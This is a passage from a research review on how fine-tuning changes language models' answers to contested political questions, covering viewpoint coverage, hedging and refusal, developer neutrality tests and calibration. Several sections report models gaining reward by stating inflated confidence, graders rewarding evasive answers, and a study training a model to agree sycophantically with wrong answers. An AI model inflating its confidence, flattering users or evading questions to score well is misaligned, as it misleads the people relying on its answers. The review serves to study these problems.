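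When the base model's answers contained a lot that the chat model's lacked, they tended to be unhelpful, for instance because they turned into computer code. The base model's helpful answers mostly repeated what the chat model had covered. Lake and colleagues concluded that the chat model had lost little of value.

GPT-4 labelled the stance of each answer to 434 controversial questions. The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model gave far more "both" answers and was more consistent over five attempts. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, the chat model had lost distributional pluralism and gained Overton pluralism. Putting a few example answers in the base model's prompt, without changing its weights, shifted its answers in the same direction.

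The stance result is more relevant here, and it fits the neutral continuations that Tam obtained from Llama 3.1. The coverage result is harder to apply to contested questions. A one-sided leaflet about abortion is a poor reply to someone who asked for information, so GPT-4 would probably rate it unhelpful. The finding that only unhelpful content disappears could then hold even if the chat model had dropped an argument that many people accept. The 50 questions also included requests for practical advice, where omitting a suggestion doesn't exclude anyone's view.

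The label "both" is also crude. Some of the 434 questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, are disputes about facts, where giving both sides equal room doesn't make an answer better. On a policy question, an answer can mention two sides and omit four other positions. It can also raise a topic without expressing what people think about it. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) reports that, with suitable prompts, Gemini 2.5's generated reviews covered 98% of the topics in human reviews, but all the models covered considerably fewer of the reviewers' perspectives on those topics.

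### Whether people find their own view in the answer

The people who hold a view are well placed to judge whether an answer includes it. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,208 Americans, selected to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Eight models each gave one answer to each of 60 questions on politics and personal values. For each of three questions, participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how far each model's answer represented it, and voted on whether they agreed with each of at least ten statements by other participants.

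An algorithm identified viewpoints from the votes by grouping participants who agreed and disagreed with the same statements, so nobody had to list positions in advance. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group holding it rates the answer at least 4 ("mostly represented") on average. The score is the share of viewpoints covered, averaged over the questions. A second version weights each viewpoint by the number of people who hold it.

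The question about gun control produced six viewpoints. Suppose an answer represents only those who want stricter laws (61% of participants) and those who want some regulation but affirm the right to bear arms (5%). It covers two of the six viewpoints and scores 0.33, but its score rises to 0.66 when each viewpoint is weighted by its share of participants.

| Viewpoints covered | Each viewpoint counts equally | Weighted by number of people |
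|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| By at least one of the eight models | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Hypothetical answer covering one viewpoint | 0.17 | 0.52 (the largest viewpoint) |

A score of 0.17 for a single viewpoint implies about six viewpoints per question, so the average model represented a little over two of them. The models scored similarly, between 0.35 and 0.41.

Pooling the eight models raises coverage to 0.69, so they do not all represent the same people and are less interchangeable than the term "hivemind" implies. On carbon emissions, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini represented the majority who favoured regulation, while Llama 4 Maverick represented a minority who wanted to protect the economy. But some of the gain is probably luck, because each viewpoint gets eight chances to pass a noisy threshold.

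On the weighted scores, an answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question would beat every model except DeepSeek V3. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest this is because ratings vary more within large groups, which makes the threshold harder to reach. Balance may be another reason. Someone whose view gets one paragraph out of six might reasonably rate the answer a 3, and if everyone did so, an answer that included all six views would score zero. The ranking of models was stable under other thresholds, but the low absolute scores may partly reflect thin treatment of views rather than their absence.

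The choice of judge also affects the results. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings on the 15 political questions. The predicted scores reproduced the ranking of models well overall, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.33 on Gemini's predictions and 0.23 on people's ratings, a difference that moved it from second-last place to near the top. Lake and colleagues relied on GPT-4 for their coverage ratings, and a model judge may similarly overrate answers that sound comprehensive. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* warns that coverage can be inflated by listing more views, including ones that nobody supports, and human ratings also protect against this.

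### Neutral answers can leave views out

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models rated more politically neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (r = −0.41). The neutrality ratings came from an earlier study in which people judged which of two answers leaned more toward Democrats or Republicans, and the comparison used the seven models and 15 questions that both studies included. People in the earlier study rated o4-mini the second most slanted model, but it had the highest coverage on these questions.

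With only seven models, a correlation of this size would arise by chance about a third of the time, so it doesn't establish a trade-off, but it is a reason to measure the two properties separately. Slant compares the treatment of two parties. An answer can have no slant because it takes a vague centrist position that neither libertarians nor socialists recognise as theirs, while an answer that represents five viewpoints can look biased because three of them are associated with Democrats. Meta's models may be an example. Meta reports that Llama 4 shows a strong political lean half as often as Llama 3.3, but Llama 4 Maverick covered fewer viewpoints than Llama 3.3.

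Coverage can also fall once the user reveals a belief. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found this by breaking real people's comments into separate claims and checking how many a model includes.

### Which account fits contested questions

Lake and colleagues are right that, for open-ended answers, fine-tuning often replaces a series of one-sided answers with one answer that includes more than one side. But they are too optimistic about how much of the range survives. Coverage of about two viewpoints in six is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole useful range has moved into that one answer, even if the strict threshold lowers the figure somewhat.

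Poole-Dayan and colleagues didn't test base models. Five base-model answers to a question about gun control might together represent four of the six groups, or they might include three versions of the same argument and a page of irrelevant code. Nobody can say how much of the missing coverage is due to fine-tuning until participants rate such a set alongside a single fine-tuned answer.

The claim that the range of views shrinks is much stronger for simulated surveys. Each simulated respondent has to choose one option, so its answer can't include the other views, and the model's ability to describe the full distribution helps only a researcher who asks for it. The claim is also stronger for a chatbot that takes a side by default. For example, the copies of Llama that Liu and colleagues trained to favour one party did not include the other party's views in a longer answer.

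A base model that leaves the libertarian position on guns out of one answer may include it in the next, but if a fine-tuned model gives everyone nearly the same answer, even a balanced one, every reader misses whatever position it omits. *Narrowing the Horizon* points out that coverage scores don't identify which topics a model omits. *POW* (2025) gives some indication by testing which political positions models will argue for. Most of the models it audited would not or could not defend authoritarian positions, or positions that combine right-wing economics with social liberalism.

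## Hedging, neutrality and refusal

Many fine-tuned models answer contested questions without committing to a position. They do this in several ways, and a study that gives all of these ways the same label can badly misdescribe a model.

### Four kinds of answer

When asked whether cities should cap rents, a chatbot might decline to discuss politics, explain what a rent cap is without giving a view, or list the arguments for and against. It might also say that caps are a good idea on balance, although they can discourage building. Only this last answer takes a stance. The explanation and the list are both hedges, but readers learn much more about the disagreement from the list.

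Researchers classify such answers in different ways. Bhatia and colleagues used only the labels "support", "neutral" and "oppose". In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues used six labels, including one for refusals, to classify texts that models wrote about Swedish election issues. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that counts refusals and, separately, answers that acknowledge opposing perspectives, even if only in a caveat. The table shows the rent-cap answers classified under each set of definitions.

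| Answer on rent caps | Three-label scheme | Swedish study | Test for Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines to discuss them | Neutral | Refusal | Refusal |
| Explains what they are | Neutral | Neutral/ambivalent | Counted under neither heading |
| Lists arguments on both sides | Neutral | Neutral/ambivalent | Opposing perspectives |
| Supports them, with caveats | Support | Mostly pro | Opposing perspectives |

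The three-label scheme gives refusals and balanced answers the same label, as it did for the WildChat demonstrations. The test for Claude has a different flaw, since it can count a one-sided essay with a single "however" the same as an even survey of the debate.

Averaging also hides how often a model hedged, took a side or refused. Bruinsma and colleagues converted their labels to a scale from +2 (only arguments in favour) to −2 (only arguments against) and averaged each model's score on an issue over 77 writing tasks. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, xAI's model Grok wrote 12 texts in favour, 25 neutral ones and 37 against, 20 of which didn't mention the other side. Its average was −0.46, which looks like mild opposition. A score of zero is even harder to interpret, because a model can get it either by hedging every time or by arguing each side equally often. The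 average excludes refusals, so a model that refused 70 tasks and wrote seven wholly supportive texts would get the maximum score.

Model graders can make a similar mistake. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request. Training a model with such a grader would reward these evasive answers.

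### Partisan structure behind neutral answers

A model that hedges may have lost the partisan associations it learned in pre-training, or it may have kept them and stopped expressing them. Tam investigated this in Llama 3.1 8B by comparing the base model's internal activity with that of the Instruct version.

At each of its 32 layers, the model represents the text it is processing as a list of 4,096 numbers. Earlier work ran the Instruct model on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and fitted a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the author's party from these numbers. The probe defines a direction in the model's internal space, and a text's position along that direction is its partisan score, with positive scores on the Republican side. At layer 18, a Republican tweet scored higher than a Democratic one in 93.5% of random pairings.

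Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences about political issues, history, science and everyday matters. The base model's scores ran from −0.5 to 1.253 and the Instruct model's from −0.011 to 0.388, so the base model's range was more than four times as wide. The standard deviation also fell, from 0.235 to 0.07, and a few extreme prompts don't explain the difference. Without its highest-scoring prompt, which was about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the base model's standard deviation would still be about 0.20.

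Nearly all the Instruct model's scores were slightly positive, yet its answers didn't lean right. To find out why, Tam trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a small number of active "features" from a large dictionary. A researcher can often tell what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most. Five features had recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or advocacy on abortion and guns. In the base model, these features activated sporadically and sometimes on unrelated prompts. The one for abortion and guns, for example, also responded to a prompt about a healthy breakfast. In the Instruct model, all five stayed at zero on all 84 prompts.

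About two-thirds of the average score was a constant that reflects the typical congressional tweet and is the same for every prompt. Most of the active features' contribution came from a single feature that responds to formal text with numbered points and cited sources, a format more common in the Republicans' tweets. The positive scores therefore came partly from the layout of the hedged answers, which the probe counted as a Republican leaning.

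Tam also strengthened individual features as the two models generated text. With the anti-Biden feature strengthened, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model kept describing their official aims. Tam concludes that fine-tuning cut the connection between partisan structure and the text the model produces, but left the structure in place. Because it can be reactivated, the model's neutrality is less secure than it appears from its ordinary answers.

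The study gives good evidence that partisan information survives fine-tuning, because the probe was fitted on the fine-tuned model and separates the parties well there. It gives weaker evidence about what fine-tuning changed, because the base model had no probe of its own, and Tam warns that without one its scores can't be read as partisan leanings. Some of the narrowing may have nothing to do with politics, since the Instruct model's activity was more uniform in general. It used 244 different features across the 84 prompts, against 706 for the base model. Tam also reports that strengthening a feature moved both models' partisan scores by the same amount, but this had to happen, because the shift depends only on the feature and the probe. The experiment tested two policy features on 12 prompts in one small model, so it gives little support to a general claim about how fine-tuning works.

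Meta did not use reinforcement learning on this model, so a model can learn to hedge this consistently without it. The comparison can't show how much of the hedging comes from SFT and how much from DPO. Demonstrations might be enough to produce it, as they were with WildChat. Preference judgments may add to the effect, because balanced answers can win when training pools the votes of divided raters.

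### Which topics draw a hedge

The Swedish study shows in the most detail where current commercial models hedge. Bruinsma and colleagues took 97 policy proposals from popular online voter guides and added 10 of their own. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as policy briefs, opinion pieces and social-media captions, and wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of each prompt. Six models wrote about 146,000 usable texts, which Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled.

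The table shows how many of the 107 proposals received the same label in at least half of a model's texts when the prompt was neutral. The refusal rates cover all three prompt wordings.

| Model | Mainly supportive | Mainly neutral | No majority label | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 7 | 77 | 23 | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 37 | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 55 | 0.9% |
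| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 54 | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 58 | 2.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 48 | 0.7% |

GPT hedged far more than any other model but hardly ever refused, so counting only refusals would make it look like one of the two most forthcoming of the six.

The supportive majorities are poor evidence of what the models favour, because the models seem to have argued largely for whatever the prompt proposed. No model mainly opposed any proposal, which Bruinsma and colleagues say may reflect how the proposals were chosen and worded. One of their examples of a neutral prompt asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, and the natural response is an essay in favour. The five models other than Grok supported introducing a third legal gender (+0.83 on average) and also supported repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), although these proposals have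 opposing aims.

Comparing models on the same proposal avoids much of this problem, and in these comparisons Grok stands out on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, the other five models averaged −0.03, while Grok scored +1.22. Grok was also more supportive of banning burqas in public and of life sentences for teenagers. In the study's press release, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026), co-author Moa Johansson links the difference to Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views. The study didn't test that explanation, but it does show that one developer's model can take a firm stance on a topic where most models take no clear side.

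The "middle ground" in the press release's title needs some care because, although the Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, none of the differences between parties was statistically significant for any model after correction for multiple comparisons. Hedging also affects the distances directly. The voter guides code each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2, while a model that hedges on everything scores 0. Such a model will always be closest to the party that most often chose "agree" or "disagree" over "completely agree" or "completely disagree", regardless of that party's policies.

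Most of the hedging disappeared when the prompt told the models which side to argue. The models followed instructions to argue in favour 83–93% of the time on average, and instructions to argue against at least 97% of the time. These figures, like the others, depend on Gemini's labels, and the researchers had not yet completed their planned check by human coders.

Some political positions are much harder to get from a model than others. For *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi had 27 models write essays on the 62 statements of the Political Compass, first with no assigned role and then in eight extreme political roles. They plotted the positions on a map with an economic and a social axis and measured how much of the map each model covered, which they call its Overton window. The windows ranged from 0.3% of the map for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

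A model's default position is a poor predictor of the size of its window. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 were both near the centre by default, but DeepSeek-R1's window covered 1.3% of the map and GPT-4's covered 45.1%. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the widest window and a default position well to the left. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the average position and the range as separate properties. The windows of OpenAI's and Meta's models mostly grew from one generation to the next. Llama's grew from 1.7% in version 2 to 50.6% in version 4.

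*POW* maps broad regions of politics rather than topics, because it does not identify the individual statements on which a model held back. A narrow window may also mean that a model, especially a small one, is bad at playing a role. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the essays, and it agreed with the researchers on the direction of 90% of the 248 they checked.

### How developers test for neutrality

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published tests of political bias, and the tests reward different behaviour. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, worded from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking grades the answers for five faults: stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view,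 and refusing without a valid reason. A model loses marks both for taking a stance and for refusing without a valid reason, so it does best by engaging with the question and staying balanced.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Refusals were rare. The most common faults were personal opinions, one-sided coverage and amplification. They appeared mainly on emotionally charged questions, and charged liberal wording had the largest effect. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Because that total includes responses to non-political requests, such as those for recipes or code, readers can infer almost nothing from the figure about how often political answers are slanted.

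Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, objects that OpenAI never defines bias. The five faults do amount to a working definition, but they describe how a chatbot should behave in conversation and don't specify what a fair account of immigration would contain.

Anthropic tests models for political even-handedness using 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair contains matching requests from opposite political sides, such as requests for two opposing persuasive essays on healthcare. A pair counts as even-handed if the answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Llama 4 also refused most often, at 9%.

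A model can do well on this test without hedging, by writing two equally good one-sided essays. Even Claude Opus 4.1, which acknowledged opposing views most often, did so in only 46% of its answers. Grok's 96% is therefore compatible with its results in Sweden, because Anthropic's test mostly measures how well a model helps each side on request, while the neutral Swedish prompts show which side, if any, it takes when the user hasn't chosen one. A model that hedges by default can still favor one side. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a test in which models were told to name one candidate in US midterm races without hedging. GPT-6.1 Sol picked the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 picked the Republican in 92%.

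Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers, including its own. GPT-5 agreed with it on 92% of the pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another on 85%. The agreement between the models rules out simple favouritism by one grader, but if people often disagree about what is even-handed, the two models may just have the same preferences. The comparison between companies is also uneven, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation), while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without them. Anthropic says these prompts can noticeably affect the scores.

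Scores have since risen close to the maximum. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models gives Claude Mythos 5.1 an even-handedness score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, while refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain came from requests for humorous political stories and requests to persuade the user, which the earlier model had handled less evenly. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, reports that Anthropic's October figure for three newer models was 99%. In the site's own small test, which used a judge from outside Anthropic, two Claude models were rated even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. Scores this high can hardly distinguish one model from the next, and they still show little about how a model frames an issue when nobody has asked it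 to argue.

### Whether hedging is the right default

The main defence of hedging is that an assistant should not push its own views on its users. Anthropic argues that a model which favours some views, even subtly, fails to respect users' independence. The number of users makes this more serious, because a chatbot that supports rent caps would repeat that opinion in millions of private conversations, whereas a newspaper columnist who supports them is one voice among many. Bruinsma and colleagues cite research suggesting that opinionated writing assistance can shift people's attitudes, sometimes without their noticing.

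There is some evidence that users want neutrality too. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers, and more users trusted answers from models prompted to be neutral. This is a weaker argument than the one from independence, because people may also trust a balanced answer when balance isn't warranted.

An answer that gives equal space to both sides of whether vaccines cause autism is misleading because it creates false balance. In principle, the developers' standards allow a one-sided answer to such a question. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and Anthropic asks for several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Their graders still have to decide which questions meet these conditions.

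Anthropic's measure could itself encourage false balance, because it checks for equally strong evidence in both answers of a pair. If most research found that rent caps reduce construction, an accurate model would have more to cite when asked for evidence that they do than when asked for evidence that they don't, and it might score lower as a result. Tam's findings raise a similar worry. Tam describes the Instruct model's output as neutral and multi-perspective on all 84 prompts, one of which began "Evolution by natural selection is". A good completion of that sentence would describe the theory rather than list arguments for and against it.

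A deeper objection is that choosing which topics to hedge on is itself a stance. One of the character traits Anthropic has used in training Claude is not taking sides on controversial subjects such as abortion, gun control, immigration and social justice. Few people would want a model to avoid taking sides on whether women should be allowed to vote. Somebody has to decide which questions to treat as settled, and the model will not seem neutral to people who reject the settled answer. Which questions are contested also varies by country. In the Swedish voter guides, three parties completely agreed with introducing a third legal gender and four completely disagreed, so the question is plainly contested there, whereas Anthropic built its test mainly around political debate in the United States.

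Hedged answers also contain choices about framing. The Instruct model wrote that federal diversity programmes "are designed to promote diversity, equity, and inclusion", and Tam counts this as balanced. The description is accurate, but supporters would introduce the programmes the same way, and an opponent would want it to mention preferential treatment. A bare description can adopt one side's account without appearing to take a side, whereas a list of arguments would at least include some of the opponent's.

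These objections limit the defence of hedging but do not defeat it. Respect for users' independence is a good reason for a chatbot to withhold its verdict on rent caps from someone who only wanted to understand the issue, but it does not justify refusing the question or replying only that the matter is complex, since someone who gets no arguments is in no better position to form a view. It also does not determine which questions a developer should treat as contested. Bruinsma and colleagues cite the argument that removing all political judgment from a model is neither feasible nor necessarily desirable, and the need to choose these questions seems enough to show that it is not feasible.

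## Whether fine-tuned models are too confident on value questions

A model that takes the same stance in nearly every answer appears to be confident in it. It is easy to check whether the model is too confident when a question has a known answer, but it is not obvious what "too confident" means when the question is contested.

### Calibration error and its limits

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

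$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Here B_m is the set of answers in bin m and N is the total number of answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 95% confidence and 80 of them are right. The gap in that bin is 0.15. If it also gives 300 answers at 60% confidence and 180 of them are right, the second bin has no gap. The first bin holds a quarter of the answers, so the ECE is a quarter of 0.15, or about 0.04.

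A model can have a low ECE even if it is just as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, a model that is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Many researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

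Both measures need right answers. Suppose the public splits 60/40 in favour of rent caps and a model supports them 98% of the time. That is the share the RLHF formula predicts for a 60/40 split among raters at λ = 0.1. The distance between the model and the public is 0.38, but it can't be counted as error because the question has no right answer.

Treating the majority's view as the right answer makes this problem worse. The model that supports rent caps 98% of the time would then have a gap of only 0.02, while a model that matched the public exactly would have a gap of 0.40. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, found the same problem in real data. They used sentence pairs for which 100 people had each judged whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither, often with different answers. A predictor that reproduced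 the human split perfectly had an ECE of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a small language model trained for the task. A standard correction to RoBERTa's probabilities cut its ECE to 0.03, but its average distance from the human split fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

### What to compare confidence with instead

Baan and colleagues propose measuring that distance separately for each question. Their measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probability for each answer and the share of people who chose it, which is 0.38 in the rent-cap example. This still requires choosing a population, and a large distance is a failure only if the model is supposed to represent that population. For example, someone who is certain that the death penalty is wrong has not made a calibration error just because 40% of the country disagrees.

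A second option is to compare a model's stated confidence with how consistently it answers. If its stated confidence in rent caps is 70% but it supports them in 98 of 100 answers, the stated confidence is a poor guide to its behaviour. This check doesn't require an outside standard such as public opinion, but without one, a model passes if its stated confidence is 100% and it always gives the same one-sided answer.

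Researchers can also check a model's stated certainty on its own, but only if the claim could turn out to be false. They could check "I am 90% sure that rent caps reduce construction" or an estimate of how many people support caps, but not "I am 90% sure that cities should cap rents."

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish the probabilities a model assigns to its words, the confidence it states, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. These signals often don't match. Users see only the text, so when a model hedges in conversation, they can't tell if its probabilities lean strongly one way.

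### Fine-tuning and factual confidence

Evidence that fine-tuning harms calibration on factual questions goes back at least to OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023), which documented the effect of RLHF. Few developers have published such results since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine more recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

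Outside researchers have filled some of the gap using open models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested the base and fine-tuned versions of six models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They tested the fine-tuned versions both with a plain prompt, like the base models', and in the chat format users normally see. The table shows the ECE.

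| Model | Base | Fine-tuned, plain prompt | Fine-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Fine-tuning raised the error in all six models, by 0.131 on average, and the chat format added another 0.027. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points. The increase in error ranged from 0.02 for the larger Llama to 0.32 for the smaller Gemma, which suggests that it depends on what each developer did. The comparison covers post-training as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of preference fine-tuning.

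Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, come closer to isolating the effect of preference fine-tuning. They asked a model trained with PPO, a model trained with DPO, and the SFT version of each to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The SFT models' ratings covered much of the scale, while the PPO and DPO models' ratings were mostly high.

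To find a cause of this overconfidence, researchers attached random confidence scores to answers from a benchmark for reward models. When two copies of the same answer differed only in that score, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with high confidence (7 to 10) than to the one with low confidence (0 to 3), even for answers that the benchmark marks as the worse of a pair. A model trained on such rewards can get higher rewards by stating higher confidence, without improving its answers.

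Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. On a set of school mathematics problems, this lowered Llama 3 8B's ECE by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary PPO, and accuracy went up by 2.7 points. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during training:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

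Here r̂ is the reward for the answer without its confidence score, r̄ is a running average of past rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the model stated 90% confidence, an answer gains 0.8 when it scores 1 above average and loses 0.8 when it scores 1 below. Both remedies improved calibration across six datasets and kept accuracy about the same as with ordinary PPO.

### Overconfidence in a model's own answers

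Part of the overconfidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the fine-tuned models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 0.16 to 0.27 higher when the answer appeared as the model's own reply, depending on how the researchers asked for the confidence estimate.

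This suggests a remedy that needs no retraining, which is to present the model's answer as the user's own and then ask for a confidence rating. Doing so reduced ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average. However, the test favored this remedy. The researchers presented all four options of each question in turn, so three-quarters of the proposed answers were wrong, and anything that lowered confidence across the board would have improved the score.

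Training a model to be sycophantic, or to agree with the user, had almost no effect on calibration in the best direct test. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, used GRPO to reward Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers, with a further bonus for confident wording. ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions rose only from 0.097 to 0.103, well within chance (p = 0.38). Sahoo suggests that the model resisted the training, since it had corrected the planted error in two of three sample prompts beforehand. Despite the paper's title, the result is not evidence of a collapse, but a short training run on one model can't rule out an effect from stronger training.

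### Rewards for checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems can also make models overconfident. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, and its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy improves during such training, which can lower ECE by itself, so they also measured a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This version rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

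Ma and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to the training objective. Without a term rewarding variety, any mixture of correct solutions earns the same reward as a single one, so nothing in the objective favours a mixture. Their claim that the optimum puts all the probability on a single correct solution is too strong. They also prove that once a model is overconfident, a training step that improves accuracy conflicts with one that improves calibration, provided that confidence and correctness are positively related. This would explain why earlier methods that put both goals into one reward improved calibration but reduced accuracy.

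The paper's own method has the model state its confidence after its solution, and rewards the two parts separately. The reward for the confidence statement depends partly on how many of the solutions sampled for the same problem were correct, which is a steadier target than a single success or failure. The resulting model was as accurate as one trained with ordinary GRPO. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.128, compared with 0.435 for Qwen3-8B before the training.

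*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem, using a different measure. As GRPO made the models more accurate, their confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. The paper's proposed method updates the model most on correct answers given with low confidence and wrong answers given with high confidence. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it improved how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones by up to 15%, with accuracy at least comparable to GRPO's.

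Fine-tuning therefore need not make models overconfident on questions with known answers. The successful training remedies all change how the reward depends on confidence, and all need some signal of which answers are good.

### When every sample agrees

Another way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. This fails if fine-tuning makes a model repeat itself whether or not it is right. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one cluster, so agreement between samples couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On those questions, the uncertainty in the model's word-by-word probabilities still distinguished them slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.603.

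In a subset of 200 questions, 1.0% had a single cluster with the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% with the fine-tuned version. The share was much lower for other fine-tuned models, at 5.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, 1.0% for Mistral 7B and 0.5% for Tülu 3.

The 40% figure is very uncertain. Liu's main method clusters answers that share enough pairs of adjacent letters, so it measures wording more than meaning, and the answers were at most 40 tokens long. On 50 questions, the share whose answers all fell into one cluster dropped from 32% to 8% when the limit rose to 200 tokens, although the paper's abstract gives 33.5% for 200 tokens on a larger set. Clustering with models that test whether two answers imply each other 
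produced a single cluster on 6–9% of questions, while a method based on similarity of meaning produced one on 79%. The difference between the base and fine-tuned Qwen models is still large enough to be credible despite these problems.

Liu also concludes that DPO causes the collapse and SFT does not, which would contradict the stage-by-stage results for Olmo 3. The evidence comes mainly from Zephyr, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. Out of 200 questions, the share showing collapse rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% (three questions) after SFT and 4.0% (eight questions) after DPO. The average number of clusters fell by nearly the same amount at both stages (0.64 and 0.63), so the two seem about equally responsible.

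Agreement between samples can be misleading even in models that don't collapse in this way. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), two models answered 100 trivia questions and made 17 errors between them. In six of those cases, every additional sample supported the wrong answer. The models' stated confidence predicted whether an answer was correct much better than agreement did, with an AUROC of about 0.95 against 0.78. But stated confidence is not informative in all models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small fine-tuned models report close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

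On a contested question, agreement between a model's repeated answers has even less to do with certainty. A model that gives the same survey of arguments about rent caps ten times is consistent but expresses no confidence in either side.

### Moral dilemmas

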